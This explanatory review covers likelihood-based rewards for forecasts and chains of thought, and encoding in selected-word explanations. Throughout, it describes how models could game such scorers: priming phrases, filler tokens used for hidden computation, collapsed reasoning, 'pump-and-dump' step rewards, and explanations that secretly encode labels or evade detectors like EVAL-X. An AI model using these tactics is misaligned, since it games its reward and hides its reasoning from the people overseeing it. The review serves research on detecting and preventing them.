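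Context does better in many individual cases, which the averages don't show. In one of Ranard's examples, a paper substitutes a power series into a differential equation and writes out the two sides in turn. The hidden text completes a bracket on the right-hand side and then simplifies the result. GPT-5.5, at medium effort, completed the bracket correctly and reached an equivalent simplification, but grouped the terms differently. Its forecast gained 0.288 over the empty prompt. The same-budget context gained 0.321, which is 0.033 more, although it included none of this algebra. The lines just before the equation give the left-hand side, which shares many symbols with the right-hand side and ends in the same way.

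A writer in this setup could not earn the 0.321 simply by pasting the preceding lines into the forecast slot. The same-budget control does not use that slot. It drops the "first equation" layout, so the scorer reads the paper's text followed directly by the start of the equation. In a pilot, Ranard put the same source text into the slot, and it did no better than an empty slot. The layout presents whatever is in the slot as the end of the equation, so the scorer probably predicted that the copied sentences would come next.

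The layout alone therefore defends against at least crude copying. The same-budget control is also harder to beat than a writer that pastes in the same text, which makes GPT-5.5's lead over it more convincing. But the pilot tested only plain source text. A writer might get around the layout by reworking earlier formulas to look like an ending, or by writing the command that closes the first equation and then adding any notes before the "same equation" began.

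Ranard has another argument that shortcuts won't take over completely. GPT-5.5's high-effort forecasts scored −0.10 or better on 16.3% of endings, close to the maximum of zero. A string with no information about the particular equation should not score that well on many different equations. This argument is persuasive for equations the writer can solve. When the writer can't solve the equation, its forecast may be of little use, so a shortcut could more easily beat it.

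### Fine-tuning the scorer on context alone

The controls so far test copying better than priming, because ordinary source text isn't chosen to make the scorer predict better. No one can try every priming phrase, so Ranard used the copy of Qwen3-8B that he had fine-tuned on context alone. He trained it on an objective based on clipLL₂, using LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged.

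Fine-tuning can adjust many of the scorer's weights at once by following the gradient, so it should find most of the general improvements that a short priming phrase could produce through the input, and probably more. If the ordinary scorer with a forecast still does better than the fine-tuned scorer without one, general priming is unlikely to explain the forecast's success.

The fine-tuned scorer gained 0.200 over the empty prompt on a smaller set of 220 endings from 25 papers. This gain is not comparable to the 0.298 in the table because the equations differ. On the same 220 endings, GPT-5.5's forecasts beat the fine-tuned scorer by 0.082 per token (standard error 0.013), but GPT-5.4 nano's forecasts did not beat it.

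Together these figures imply that GPT-5.5's forecasts gained about 0.282 over the empty prompt on those endings, so a scorer that read no forecast could reach about seven-tenths of that gain. A good forecast also shows the scorer the general form of the ending, just as naming one of two symbols in the earlier example also ruled out the other six, so it doesn't follow that seven-tenths of the forecasts' effect was priming. But a reward measured against the empty prompt would credit the whole gain, and a writer might get a large part of it with less effort.

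The remaining 0.082 is the best evidence in the study that forecasts contain something specific to the equation, but it might not come from a derivation. Fine-tuning on other papers teaches the scorer habits that many papers share, but not the notation that a new paper introduced outside the scorer's excerpt. GPT-5.5 had read 10,000 characters of that paper, so some of its advantage may come from using the right symbols.

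Nano's forecasts had a positive lift over nearby context, but the comparison shows that such a lift is weak evidence of useful forecasting. The forecasts may still contain real information that helps the scorer less than fine-tuning does. A developer could test this by giving the forecasts to the fine-tuned scorer and seeing whether they add anything, which is the approach Hewitt and colleagues recommend for probes.

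### Longer passages of prose

Ranard ran a separate test on longer passages that mix prose and formulas, using 661 cuts from 40 papers. The writer was again given 10,000 characters, but it wrote a continuation of about 1,800 characters, and the scorer received the first 1,000. The scorer's prompt contained the last 2,000 characters before the cut, then the forecast, labelled as notes about what comes next, then the same 2,000 characters again. The control prompt was 3,000 characters of unbroken text from the paper.

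Much less of the lift remained. At high effort, GPT-5.5 beat the control by 0.035 per token over the first 50 tokens of the real continuation, but by only 0.011 over the first 400. At the same effort, nano beat it by 0.013 and 0.001, and nano's low-effort forecasts were slightly worse than the control over 400 tokens. The test still separated the two models clearly, and it ranked nano's three effort levels in the expected order. It barely separated GPT-5.5's effort levels, since that model scored 0.033 over the first 50 tokens with no reasoning.

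A long passage can continue in many reasonable ways, so a forecast that anticipates the next sentence may not help predict the next paragraph. The shortcuts are less affected, because a hint about notation or style can stay useful for the whole passage. Ranard found that a scorer fine-tuned on context could beat the ordinary scorer with forecasts more easily on long passages than in the equation task.

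Ranard therefore fine-tuned two scorers for the prose test. He trained one on prompts that contained nano's forecasts, so that it would learn to use them, and the other on recent context alone. The scorer with forecasts did better under the capped measure, most clearly over the first part of the passage, but not on raw log-likelihood. Neither scorer was trained to avoid the very improbable tokens that dominate raw log-likelihood. Ranard calls this comparison exploratory, but it suggests that a reward for long passages would depend heavily on how the developer prepares the scorer and how much of the passage counts.

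### What the controls leave open

Ranard didn't train any model on the score, so his writers followed the prompt and had no reason to look for shortcuts. His results therefore show that the score can be used to identify good forecasts when the writers aren't trying to exploit it. Training would reinforce whatever scored best, including strategies his controls don't cover.

He identifies two such strategies. A writer could make a real forecast and add wording that primes the scorer. The forecast alone beats every control in the table, and the extra gain from priming would look like better forecasting. A writer might also find peculiar strings that exploit this scorer and have no counterpart in ordinary fine-tuning. Testing for these would require searching for them directly, which he did not attempt.

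The mixture seems the more likely of the two to result from training, because the writer could keep everything that already earns a reward. The budget limits it somewhat, since characters used for priming can't be used for the forecast. But a correct ending is often shorter than the space allowed, and the sentence about sums was only 44 characters long.

The study also covers a narrow field, and the control with the fine-tuned scorer used one scorer and 25 papers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, two of the models under test, drafted much of the code under Ranard's direction, which is another reason for an independent check. He has released the code and data and suggests a small reinforcement-learning pilot as a next step. No one appears to have published a replication or such a pilot yet.

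## What happens when models are trained on the score

Several groups have trained models on scores similar to Ranard's. In most of this work, the auxiliary output is a chain of thought, the target is a reference answer or the next part of a document, and the same network writes the chain of thought and computes the score. The clearest failure so far is that models almost completely stopped writing out their reasoning on long answers, which is neither copying nor priming.

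### How likelihood becomes a reward

For each context, the model writes several auxiliary outputs. After each one, the program inserts the true continuation in place of the model's own answer, and the scorer rates it in a single pass through the network. As in RLP, the program then subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, so training reinforces only the outputs with above-average rewards.

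An output can therefore be reinforced without being helpful. In a worked example from Hatamizadeh and colleagues, four equally likely thoughts all make the next token harder to predict, with rewards of −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30. Training reinforces the last thought because its reward is above the average of −0.55, and one update raises its probability from 25% to about 29%. The researchers defend this as a step in the right direction because the expected reward improves slightly. But if the least harmful thought is the shortest one, training will favour short thoughts.

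When the model scores itself, the reward can also rise for a reason unrelated to the auxiliary output. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* gives the gradient, which is the direction in which training changes the weights:

∇J = E[log π(a\* | p, z) ∇log π(z | p) + ∇log π(a\* | p, z)]

Here π is the model, p the prompt, z the reasoning and a\* the reference answer. The first term makes reasoning more probable when the answer scores well after it. The second term trains the model directly on the reference answer, as ordinary fine-tuning would, so the reward can rise while the reasoning does not improve. RLP leaves out the second term and updates the weights only through the tokens of the thought. However, the thought and the prediction share weights, so updating one also affects the other.

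### What earns the reward, and who scores it

Many methods reward the whole chain of thought. Gurung and Lapata's story reward, VR-CLI, instead scores a plan, and Ranard would score only the finished forecast. He argues that this puts gentler pressure on the reasoning, which would change only to the extent that this made the forecast more useful. If the scorer is given the reasoning itself, training can push the wording of that reasoning towards whatever raises the score.

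The scorer also varies. VR-CLI uses a frozen copy of the writer, while RLP compares the current model with a slowly updated copy. *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) uses the current model alone. It keeps everything the model wrote before its final boxed answer, puts the correct answer in the box, and takes the log-probability of that answer. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the current model, but scores the reference answer after every reasoning step. The paper calls this reward Marginal Information Gain (MIG) and points out that the same steps can earn a different reward later in training because the scorer has changed. A frozen scorer would give the same steps the same reward throughout training.

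Developers must also choose whether to reward probabilities or log-probabilities. VeriFree (Zhou et al., 2025) rewards the probability of the whole reference answer. This works for a short answer such as a number, but a 100-token answer has a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰ even if each token has a probability of one-half. RLPR (Yu et al., 2025) avoids this by averaging the token probabilities. Other methods use the log-probability, and some divide it by the answer's length. Dividing by length doesn't change which output scores best for a given prompt, because the reference answer is the same length for every output, but it can change how much each prompt contributes to training.

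| Method | Text that earns the reward | Scorer | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLP | The whole thought | Current model, compared with a slow copy that sees no thought | Log-probability of one token |
| VR-CLI | A chapter plan | Frozen copy of the writer | Percentage fall in perplexity |
| VeriFree | The whole reasoning | Current model | Probability of the whole answer |
| GeneralThinker | The reasoning before the boxed answer | Current model | Log-probability of the whole answer |
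| MIG | Each step of the reasoning | Current model | Log-probability per token |

### Gains in accuracy

Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that training Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, with RLP on a billion tokens of input raised its average score on a set of mathematics and science benchmarks from 30.3% to 36.0%. Ordinary continued training on the same tokens raised it to only 30.9%. After both models received the same further training on worked solutions and problems with checkable answers, the RLP model led by 42.5% to 39.9%, about half the earlier margin.

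On a 12-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, RLP raised the average from 42.8% to 61.3%. Further training reduced the lead from 18.5 points to 2.8, so most of the initial gain would probably have come from the usual training anyway. On science questions, the RLP model finished slightly behind, averaging 64.8% over several sampled answers against 66.9%.

Readers compared chapters in pairs and, on almost every measure, preferred those written with plans from the model trained with VR-CLI. The preference was stronger for science fiction and fantasy. Because the readers' judgement was independent of the score, their preference suggests that training improved the plans, although some of the reward could still have come from priming.

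For problems with checkable answers, the natural comparison is a binary reward given only for a correct answer. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* reports experiments with two three-billion-parameter models. On the MATH benchmark of competition problems, when the Qwen model always chose the most likely next token, it scored 56.8% with the log-probability reward and 55.9% with the binary reward. When it sampled tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the log-probability version fell to 44.2%, while the binary version scored 55.4%.

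The log-probability reward seems to have made the model less confident. This reward heavily penalizes giving the correct answer almost no probability, so the model leaves some probability for every plausible answer, and random sampling will sometimes pick a wrong one. However, its perplexity on the correct answers was lower, at 1.55 compared with 8.25 for the binary reward.

Two other groups got mixed results. Piao and Park found that a plain likelihood reward matched the binary one on mathematics and science (31.5% for both) and beat it on general knowledge (36.4% to 34.6%). Wang and colleagues found that rewarding the likelihood after the full chain of thought raised a three-billion-parameter model's average on text only from 60.1% to 60.5%, while a binary reward raised it to 63.9%. On MathVerse, a test of mathematics problems with diagrams, the likelihood reward lowered accuracy from 20.3%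 to 14.5%. Wang and colleagues sampled answers with some randomness, which may have put the likelihood reward at a disadvantage, as it did in the Meta team's tests. They also ran each experiment only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### Reasoning that disappears

The Meta team also trained models on mathematical proofs and replies to everyday instructions, two sets of long answers that no program could easily check. On both sets, training with the log-probability reward removed almost all of the models' reasoning.

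| Model and task | Tokens of reasoning before training | After training | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Perplexity after fine-tuning without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 474 | 9 | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Qwen, proofs | 226 | 5 | 3.27 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Llama, instructions | 134 | 14 | 3.85 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Qwen, instructions | 84 | 17 | 4.04 | 2.44 | 2.44 |

The token counts include about five tokens of formatting, so Qwen was writing almost nothing on proofs. The trained models predicted the answers much better than before, but no better than models fine-tuned on the same answers without any reasoning. The improvement came from the second term of the gradient. A developer who looked only at the rising reward could have concluded that the models were learning to reason about proofs.

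This failure happened in training, and the team partly explained it. They took 100 problems from each of two datasets and generated 1,000 chains of thought per problem with the untrained model. For a given problem, the correct answer tended to have a lower log-probability after longer chains. On proofs, this pattern disappeared when they pooled chains from all the problems, because problems differ in difficulty, but training compares only chains for the same problem. The answer was also more predictable directly after the question than after a chain of thought. Even when no chain in a group helps, training would therefore teach the model to write less, just as it reinforces the least harmful thought in the RLP example.

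The reasoning also shortened at first on mathematics problems with short answers, but later recovered. By the end, Qwen wrote 381 tokens per problem on MATH, up from 222 before training. The team cannot fully explain the difference. One of their hypotheses is that a long answer gives the model room to work things out internally as it writes, while a short answer leaves room only in the chain of thought.

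They tried to prevent the collapse by charging the model for every token below a minimum length. With r as the charge per missing token and l₀ as the minimum, a chain of |z| tokens received an extra reward of

r × min(|z| − l₀, 0)

They set r to roughly cancel the model's early gain from shortening its reasoning, and tested minimum lengths from 100 to 500 tokens. The chains stayed long but did not become useful, and the log-probability of the correct answer got worse. A stronger KL penalty had the same effect.

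In another attempt, the team first taught the model to predict answers that came after its own chains of thought. After training, the chains were about 100 to 200 tokens long, but the model still did no better than fine-tuning without reasoning. The collapse may not be inevitable, since Tang and colleagues (2025) trained on long answers for roughly ten times as long, with a related reward called JEPO, and eventually did better than fine-tuning. The first team's JEPO runs were much shorter, and the reasoning disappeared in those too.

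Llama kept its reasoning, at 470 tokens, when trained on proofs with the plain probability reward, but only because it learned almost nothing. Its perplexity stayed at 3.62. A stable reasoning length therefore doesn't show that a reward works.

### Rewarding a judge's opinion

Developers could avoid likelihoods by asking a second language model to judge whether an output looks good. Ranard cites a dialogue experiment by Gandhi and colleagues, in which a model learned to predict a person's next turn. When the reward came from a judge model, the judge's scores rose, but the likelihood of people's real replies fell. The effect was worse when the model could reason before it replied. Gandhi and colleagues also trained directly on the likelihood of the real reply, with the model as its own scorer.

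In this experiment, a proxy improved while a measure closer to the aim got worse. The judge's approval was a poor guide to real dialogue, which supports Ranard's preference for scoring real text over asking a judge. Likelihood is also an imperfect measure of how human a reply is, because people can answer the same remark in many ways, and a quite human reply may not resemble the one on record.

### When extra words are extra computation

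A transformer does a fixed amount of processing for each token. If it writes 200 tokens before an answer, the answer can draw on the results of 200 tokens' worth of extra processing. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the extra processing, regardless of the tokens' content.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) demonstrated this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. They trained transformers on two hard algorithmic tasks, one of which was to find three numbers in a list that add up to a given sum. The models could solve the tasks after a row of dots, but not when they had to answer immediately. Someone reading the dots would learn nothing about the calculation. However, the models learned to use the dots only with specific, dense supervision, so it was not clear that ordinary language models could do the same.

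Later evidence suggests that some can. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 did better on competition mathematics when its prompt contained filler, such as counting up from one. The model had to answer immediately, without reasoning in words. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51%, a modest gain that required no training on filler.

Comparing a score with text to a score without text is therefore unfair, because the difference includes the benefit of the added computation as well as that of the writer's words. Suppose the true answer has a log-probability of −2.0 with no text, −1.6 after 200 dots and −1.5 after a 200-token thought. The lift from the thought is 0.5, but its words account for only 0.1 of that. Any text of the same length would provide the other 0.4 if the model could use it equally well.

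Dots are also an imperfect control, because a model that has never seen a row of dots may score worse with them than it could after some practice. A stricter test would train a second copy of the model to predict answers after filler, for as long as the first copy trained with real thoughts. This would apply the idea behind Ranard's fine-tuned scorer to computation instead of priming.

Any scorer may benefit from extra tokens, but the risk is greater when the model that writes the text also scores it. A frozen scorer can't get better at using filler, but a model that scores itself changes during training and could learn to use its own meaningless text for hidden computation. The second term of the gradient would even train it to predict the answer from whatever it had written.

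Hatamizadeh and colleagues matched the training computation of the two methods by giving ordinary continued training 35 times as much text. RLP still did better, 43.4% to 38.0%, so its advantage did not come merely from using more computing power in training. But the reward itself does not adjust for the computation that the thought provides.

Their results do show that length matters. The average score was 11.5% when they limited the model's output to 64 tokens, far below the untrained model's 34.0%. It rose to 24.7% at 512 tokens, 38.9% at 1,024 and 42.2% at 2,048. Raising the limit to 4,096 added only 0.04 points. Longer thoughts can hold more useful steps and provide more computation, so we can't separate the two effects from these figures.

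Using filler to raise a likelihood reward is a possible risk that has not yet been documented as a result of training. In the Meta team's experiments with long answers, training removed text instead. Comparing outputs within a group also limits the risk. If all the outputs for a prompt are equally long, each gets about the same benefit from computation, and subtracting the group average cancels that benefit. The incentive to pad appears when lengths differ and the model has learned to use the padding.

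### Penalties for length and checks on format

A length penalty is the obvious guard against padding, but a uniform penalty also discourages useful reasoning. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, aim the penalty at the steps that contribute least. They divide the reasoning into steps of roughly equal length and measure how much each step changes the log-probability of the correct answer. The target length is the median for correct responses to the same problem, so harder problems get more room. A response of length L that exceeds this target incurs a total penalty of

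P = λ × (L − L_target) / L_target

where λ sets the strength. The method then divides P among the steps, in proportion to exp(−g/τ), where g is a step's gain and τ controls how sharply the method distinguishes between steps. With τ = 1 and two steps, one with a gain of 1 and the other with no gain, the useless step takes 73% of the penalty.

In their tests, this reduced the average reasoning length of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 9,775 tokens to 3,486, and accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 47.7% to 53.4%. A seven-billion-parameter model's reasoning became half as long, and its accuracy also improved slightly. Much of the original text was evidently unnecessary, since only 4% of steps had a gain above 0.5. The method rewards steps only in responses with a correct final answer, so the model gets no reward for short, wrong responses. But if filler such as a row of dots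 raised the model's log-probability for the correct answer, Li and colleagues' measure would count it as a valuable step.

Format checks address the opposite problem, in which a model skips the reasoning. In MIG, the model must put its reasoning in numbered steps in one marked section and its answer in another, with no text outside the two. A response that breaks these rules gets no reward for its steps or its format. Wang and colleagues say this prevents the model from giving an answer without structured reasoning, which is similar to what the Meta team's models came to do. Both rewards use the same parser, so the model can't exploit differences between two readings of its text.

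Parsing also helps keep the measurement accurate. How a language model splits text into tokens depends on the neighbouring characters, so inserting the true answer could change the split at the join and distort the answer's probability. VeriFree avoids this by cutting the text just before the last character of the tag that opens the answer, and the Meta team does the same. No token in the Llama or Qwen vocabularies spans that point, so every attempt is scored from the same place.

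Scoring every step creates a further loophole if the reward counts each rise in likelihood but ignores the falls. Suppose the log-probability of the answer starts at −3, drops to −5, returns to −3 and ends at −2. The two rises add up to 3, but the log-probability has increased by only 1 overall. A model could earn more by lowering the answer's likelihood and then raising it again, which Wang and colleagues call "pump-and-dump". MIG rewards a step only when it takes the log-probability above every earlier value, so this sequence earns 1. In general, the total reward is the highest value reached minus the starting value.

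That rule also has gaps. A chain whose score goes from −3 to −1 and then down to −4 earns 2, even though the answer is less likely at the end than at the start. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a mathematically invalid step can earn credit, and that a longer chain has more chances to reach a new high by luck. If each step's score varied randomly around the starting value, with a standard deviation of 0.1, a chain of four steps would earn about 0.10 on average and a chain of 16 about 0.18, with no progress in either. The parser can reject a missing step but can't detect whether a step contains any real reasoning.

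Wang and colleagues therefore combine MIG with a separate reward for a correct final answer and with fine-tuning on the model's own correct responses. On text, the three-billion-parameter model averaged 65.1% with the full method, 63.9% with the binary reward, and 63.0% with the step and format rewards alone. The final-answer reward requires a program that can recognise a correct answer, so it cannot be used for proofs, stories and most ordinary text.

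## Explanations that carry the answer in code

Researchers have studied encoding most closely in select-then-predict models. In these models, a selector reads a whole text, such as a film review, and picks out a few words. A predictor then assigns a label, such as "favourable", from those words alone. Developers usually train the two together and reward both for a correct label. The selector is the writer, the predictor is the scorer, and the selected words are the auxiliary output.

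This design is appealing because a person can see exactly which words the predictor received. Those words may not be the reason for the label, even when they look like it, as "superb acting" would for a review labelled favourable. The selector receives the whole review, so it can choose the label first and then pick words to signal it. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives a simple example, in which the selector passes on the first word of the text if the label is negative and the last word if it is positive. A predictor that has learned this rule is always right, whatever the two words are. The paper calls this failure "degeneration".

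A selection of words can easily hold such a code. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 words from a text of 100, so the choice can carry log₂ C(100, 10), or about 44 bits, while a yes-or-no label needs only one. Even a single selected word can carry 6.6 bits, because there are 100 to choose from. A tight limit on the number of words therefore reduces context copying but does almost nothing to prevent encoding.

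The predictor doesn't even need to know where in the text the words came from. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, show a selector that read a beer review, with a positive label for the beer's appearance, and passed on a single full stop. The predictor had apparently come to treat the full stop as a sign of a positive label. (They say that they cherry-picked this example.)

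### Predicting the decision from the pattern

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, use the term "Trojan explanation" for an explanation that carries information in a way its human reader would not expect. They looked for Trojan explanations in three existing select-then-predict models by training a new classifier to predict each model's decision from the pattern of selected and unselected positions, without the words. Two of the models, by Lei and colleagues (2016) and Bastings and colleagues (2019), train the selector and predictor together. The third, FRESH, trains them separately, one after the other.

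| Dataset | Random guessing | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 50.0% | 59.7% | 62.8% | 52.2% |
| AG News (news topics) | 25.0% | 41.4% | 42.4% | 35.4% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0% | 69.1% | – | 54.2% |
| Elec (product reviews) | 50.0% | 60.8% | – | 58.4% |

The pattern alone predicted the decision better than guessing in every case shown, but the pattern from Lei and colleagues' model was useless on a further dataset about clinical trials. In a second test, the classifier saw only the selected text's length and its number of capital letters and punctuation marks. On AG News, it predicted the decision correctly 46.8% of the time for Lei and colleagues' model, compared with 41.4% when it was given the same counts for the full text.

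Jacovi and Goldberg say that this does not prove the predictors used these signals. A pattern can also reveal a decision without any encoding. For example, if people who dislike a film often give their verdict at the end of the review, a selector that encodes nothing will still pick words near the end of negative reviews. The FRESH results support this caution. Its selector gets no reward from the predictor, so training gives it no incentive to encode the decision, yet its patterns also reveal the decision better than guessing. The larger figures for the two jointly trained models are consistent with some encoding, but the test cannot measure how much.

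### An evaluator that has never seen the code

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) provided stronger evidence. It studied L2X and INVASE, two methods that train a selector and a predictor together to find the important parts of an input. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, L2X could show its predictor only one pixel per image, yet the predictor identified the digit 96.0% of the time. A single pixel's value reveals very little about the digit, but the choice of which of the 784 pixels to show can carry 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3.

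Jethani and colleagues also proved that the training objective favours this result. Suppose that the input fully determines the label, that there are no more possible labels than input features, and that the objective penalises each selected feature. The best solution then selects at most one feature per example, however many features matter. The selector computes the label and encodes it in the position of that feature.

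The remedy was to replace the scorer with a separate model, EVAL-X. It learns to predict the label from inputs in which each feature has an independent 50% chance of being hidden. Because the hiding is unrelated to the label, EVAL-X cannot learn a code from it. After training, EVAL-X is given the features that the selector picked. An evaluator trained on the selector's own output lacks this protection because it can learn the same code as the original predictor.

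| Method | Accuracy on MNIST with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

On chest X-rays, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X, where guessing would give about 50%. We would expect REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' own method, to do well on this test because it trains its predictor on random selections, as EVAL-X does. The researchers therefore also asked two radiologists to rank selections from 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the other three methods ranged from 2.29 to 3.57.

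EVAL-X was designed to catch encoding, but Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) evaded it in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They first had an ordinary classifier decide whether a film review was positive or negative. They then built the "explanation" from that decision alone, by picking the words in the review most typical of reviews with the predicted label. The classifier was right 92.5% of the time. Given only the chosen words, EVAL-X was right 61.5% of the time with one word, 83.7% with ten and 92.4% with a hundred. The researchers counted a method as caught if accuracy dropped by more than 10%, so ten words were enough to avoid detection.

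I think this is closer to selective quotation than to a secret code. A word such as "dreadful" is evidence of a bad review, and a human reader would infer the same label from it that EVAL-X predicts. The explanation is still misleading, because it suggests that the classifier relied on those words, although they were chosen after the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg had described a similar problem, in which a selector chooses a label from one passage and shows the predictor a different passage that will lead it to the same label.

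Hsia and colleagues' second method is more like a code. If the writer can query EVAL-X, it can search the review for any single word that makes EVAL-X give the desired label, even if the word means nothing to a person. EVAL-X then agrees with the classifier every time. For the case where the writer has no access to EVAL-X, they trained four imitations of it and chose words by the imitations' majority vote. With 50 words, this version also escaped detection. Keeping the scorer separate from the writer prevents a shared code from forming between them, but training could still lead the writer to words that the scorer misreads.

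In a related experiment, Hsia and colleagues changed the model being tested but not its explanations. The ERASER benchmark measures comprehensiveness, which is how far a model's confidence falls when the highlighted words are deleted. The researchers added a component that detects missing words and then sharply lowers the model's confidence. On film reviews, this raised one method's comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the model's predictions on whole reviews. The score for randomly chosen highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than any method in the comparison scored without the added component.

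### A formal definition

By 2023, researchers had many examples of encoding but no general account of what they had in common. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, supplied one. Let x_v = a mean that the features in the set v have the values a. Let E_v be 1 if the selector picks exactly the set v, and 0 otherwise. The explanation is encoding if, for selections that occur with some positive probability,

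P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

The right-hand side is what can be inferred about the label y from the values alone. The left-hand side also takes into account that the selector chose to show them. If the two differ, the selector's choice contains some information about the label.

One of their examples uses three fair coins, a, b and c. If c is heads, the label matches a 90% of the time. If c is tails, it matches b 90% of the time. The explanation shows a when c is heads and b when c is tails, but it never shows c. Suppose it shows that a is heads. Someone who knows only that a is heads should give the label "heads" a probability of 70%, the average of 90% (if c is heads) and 50% (if c is tails). Someone who also knows the selection rule can infer from seeing a that c is heads, which raises the probability to 90%.

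Jethani and colleagues give a medical example of this. In patients with chest pain, a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts the risk of death. An explanation that shows only the scan leaves out the troponin result, which was the reason for looking at the scan. The explanation contains no strange symbols, and a doctor could read it without suspecting that anything was missing.

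This kind of encoding defeats several older tests. The 2019 paper on degeneration proposed adding a third model that tries to predict the label from the words the selector left out, and reducing the selector's reward when that model succeeds. This works against the first-word-or-last-word code because the informative words are among those left out. In the coin example, however, the two leftover coins carry no information about the label, so the selector would pass. Puli and colleagues prove that two published evaluations based on leftovers, ROAR and a test derived from FRESH, give this encoding explanation their best possible score.

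EVAL-X does better. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score is not encoding. (The proof assumes a perfect evaluator that scores log-probabilities, whereas Hsia and colleagues measured the accuracy of a trained one.) But when the budget is too small to show everything relevant, no explanation can reach that score, and an encoding explanation may score higher than a non-encoding one. With one coin allowed, the encoding explanation has an average log-probability of −0.44, in natural logarithms, while a non-encoding explanation that always shows coin a gets −0.61.

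Their own detector, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × I(E_v; y | x_v = a)

The second term is the average mutual information between the label and the choice of which values to select, once the reader knows the selected values. It is zero for any explanation that doesn't encode. In the coin example it is about 0.10. Puli and colleagues set α to 20, which lowers the encoding explanation's score from −0.44 to about −2.5 and leaves the non-encoding explanation's score at −0.61. With two equally likely labels, guessing scores −0.69 and no non-encoding explanation can score lower, so a score below −0.69 is a sign of encoding.

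One test of this used pictures containing an upper and a lower photograph, each of a cat or dog, and a patch whose colour determined which photograph the label came from. On EVAL-X, an explanation that showed the relevant photograph but hid the colour scored −0.41, better than the −0.61 for always showing the same photograph. STRIPE-X ranked them the other way, scoring the first explanation −0.87 and the second −0.61.

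REAL-X, the method designed to avoid encoding, also failed this test. Limited to one patch, it selected the relevant photograph and left out the colour on the whole dataset. In Jethani and colleagues' simulations, which allowed larger selections, REAL-X had always included the feature that controlled which others mattered. Training the predictor on random selections prevents arbitrary codes, but it doesn't stop a selector that can pick only a few features from leaving out the one that guided its choice.

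The last experiment used Llama 3, a language model from Meta. Each film review described the writer's day with one adjective and the film with another, and some reviews ended with an instruction to reverse the two. Llama 3 had to give the sentiment and list all the words on which it had based its selection. On more than 70% of the data, it picked the adjective that described the film but omitted the closing sentence, although that sentence determined which adjective was relevant. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

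This result shows that a model can produce encoding explanations by default, even when prompted for the missing words. It is not an example of reward hacking, because Llama 3 was not trained to help a scorer. The reviews were artificial, and the score covers only the five most common selections. STRIPE-X also depends on trained models to estimate its two terms, and with α at 20, even a small error in the penalty has a large effect.

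### Later work on selections

*Hide&Seek* (2026) reports that L2X and INVASE can leak information under less demanding conditions than those Jethani and colleagues analysed. The label only has to depend on which range a feature falls in, such as whether it is positive or negative.

Liu and colleagues studied how a code could start. They trained a selector to pick about 10% of the words in each beer review but didn't reward it for helping the predictor, so its choices were in effect random. A predictor trained on these words still reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. A predictor that had learned from full reviews reached about 58% on the same words, so they contained little real sentiment. The first predictor did poorly on new reviews, which suggests that it had mostly memorised accidental cues. In joint training, the selector would be rewarded for supplying those cues again, which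 could turn them into a code.

The defence adds a third model, an attacker, which searches each review for words that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker will find full stops in negative reviews. The predictor then trains to give both labels equal probability whenever it receives the attacker's words. After this training, the attacker succeeded only about half the time, which is no better than chance with two labels.

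An attacker could also pick out real evidence, such as a sentence of praise in a negative review. Liu and colleagues argue that this does limited harm. If praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, the predictor will still treat praise as at least 75% likely to come from a positive review, midway between the 100% it learns from the selector and the 50% it learns from the attacker. In all nine beer-review comparisons, the selected words overlapped more with human highlights with the defence than with the standard method. The largest gain was from 48.8 to 57.8 on a scale of 100. Liu and colleagues ran each text experiment with a single random seed, so the smaller gains may not be reliable.

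### When the phrasing gives the label away

Explanations in sentences have far more room for a code than selected words do, and they can reveal a label even if no one intends it. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) showed this with *e-SNLI*, a dataset of sentence pairs. Each pair's label records whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and people wrote an explanation for each label. A classifier that read only the explanations recovered the label about 97% of the time. Phrases like "cannot be both" usually signal a contradiction, while "just because" tends to signal that neither relation holds.

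An explanation can reveal the answer and still be good, since it is hard to explain why two sentences contradict each other without revealing that they do. But a model could also earn the full reward without explaining anything, by writing "cannot be both" for every contradiction and adding any two nouns from the text.

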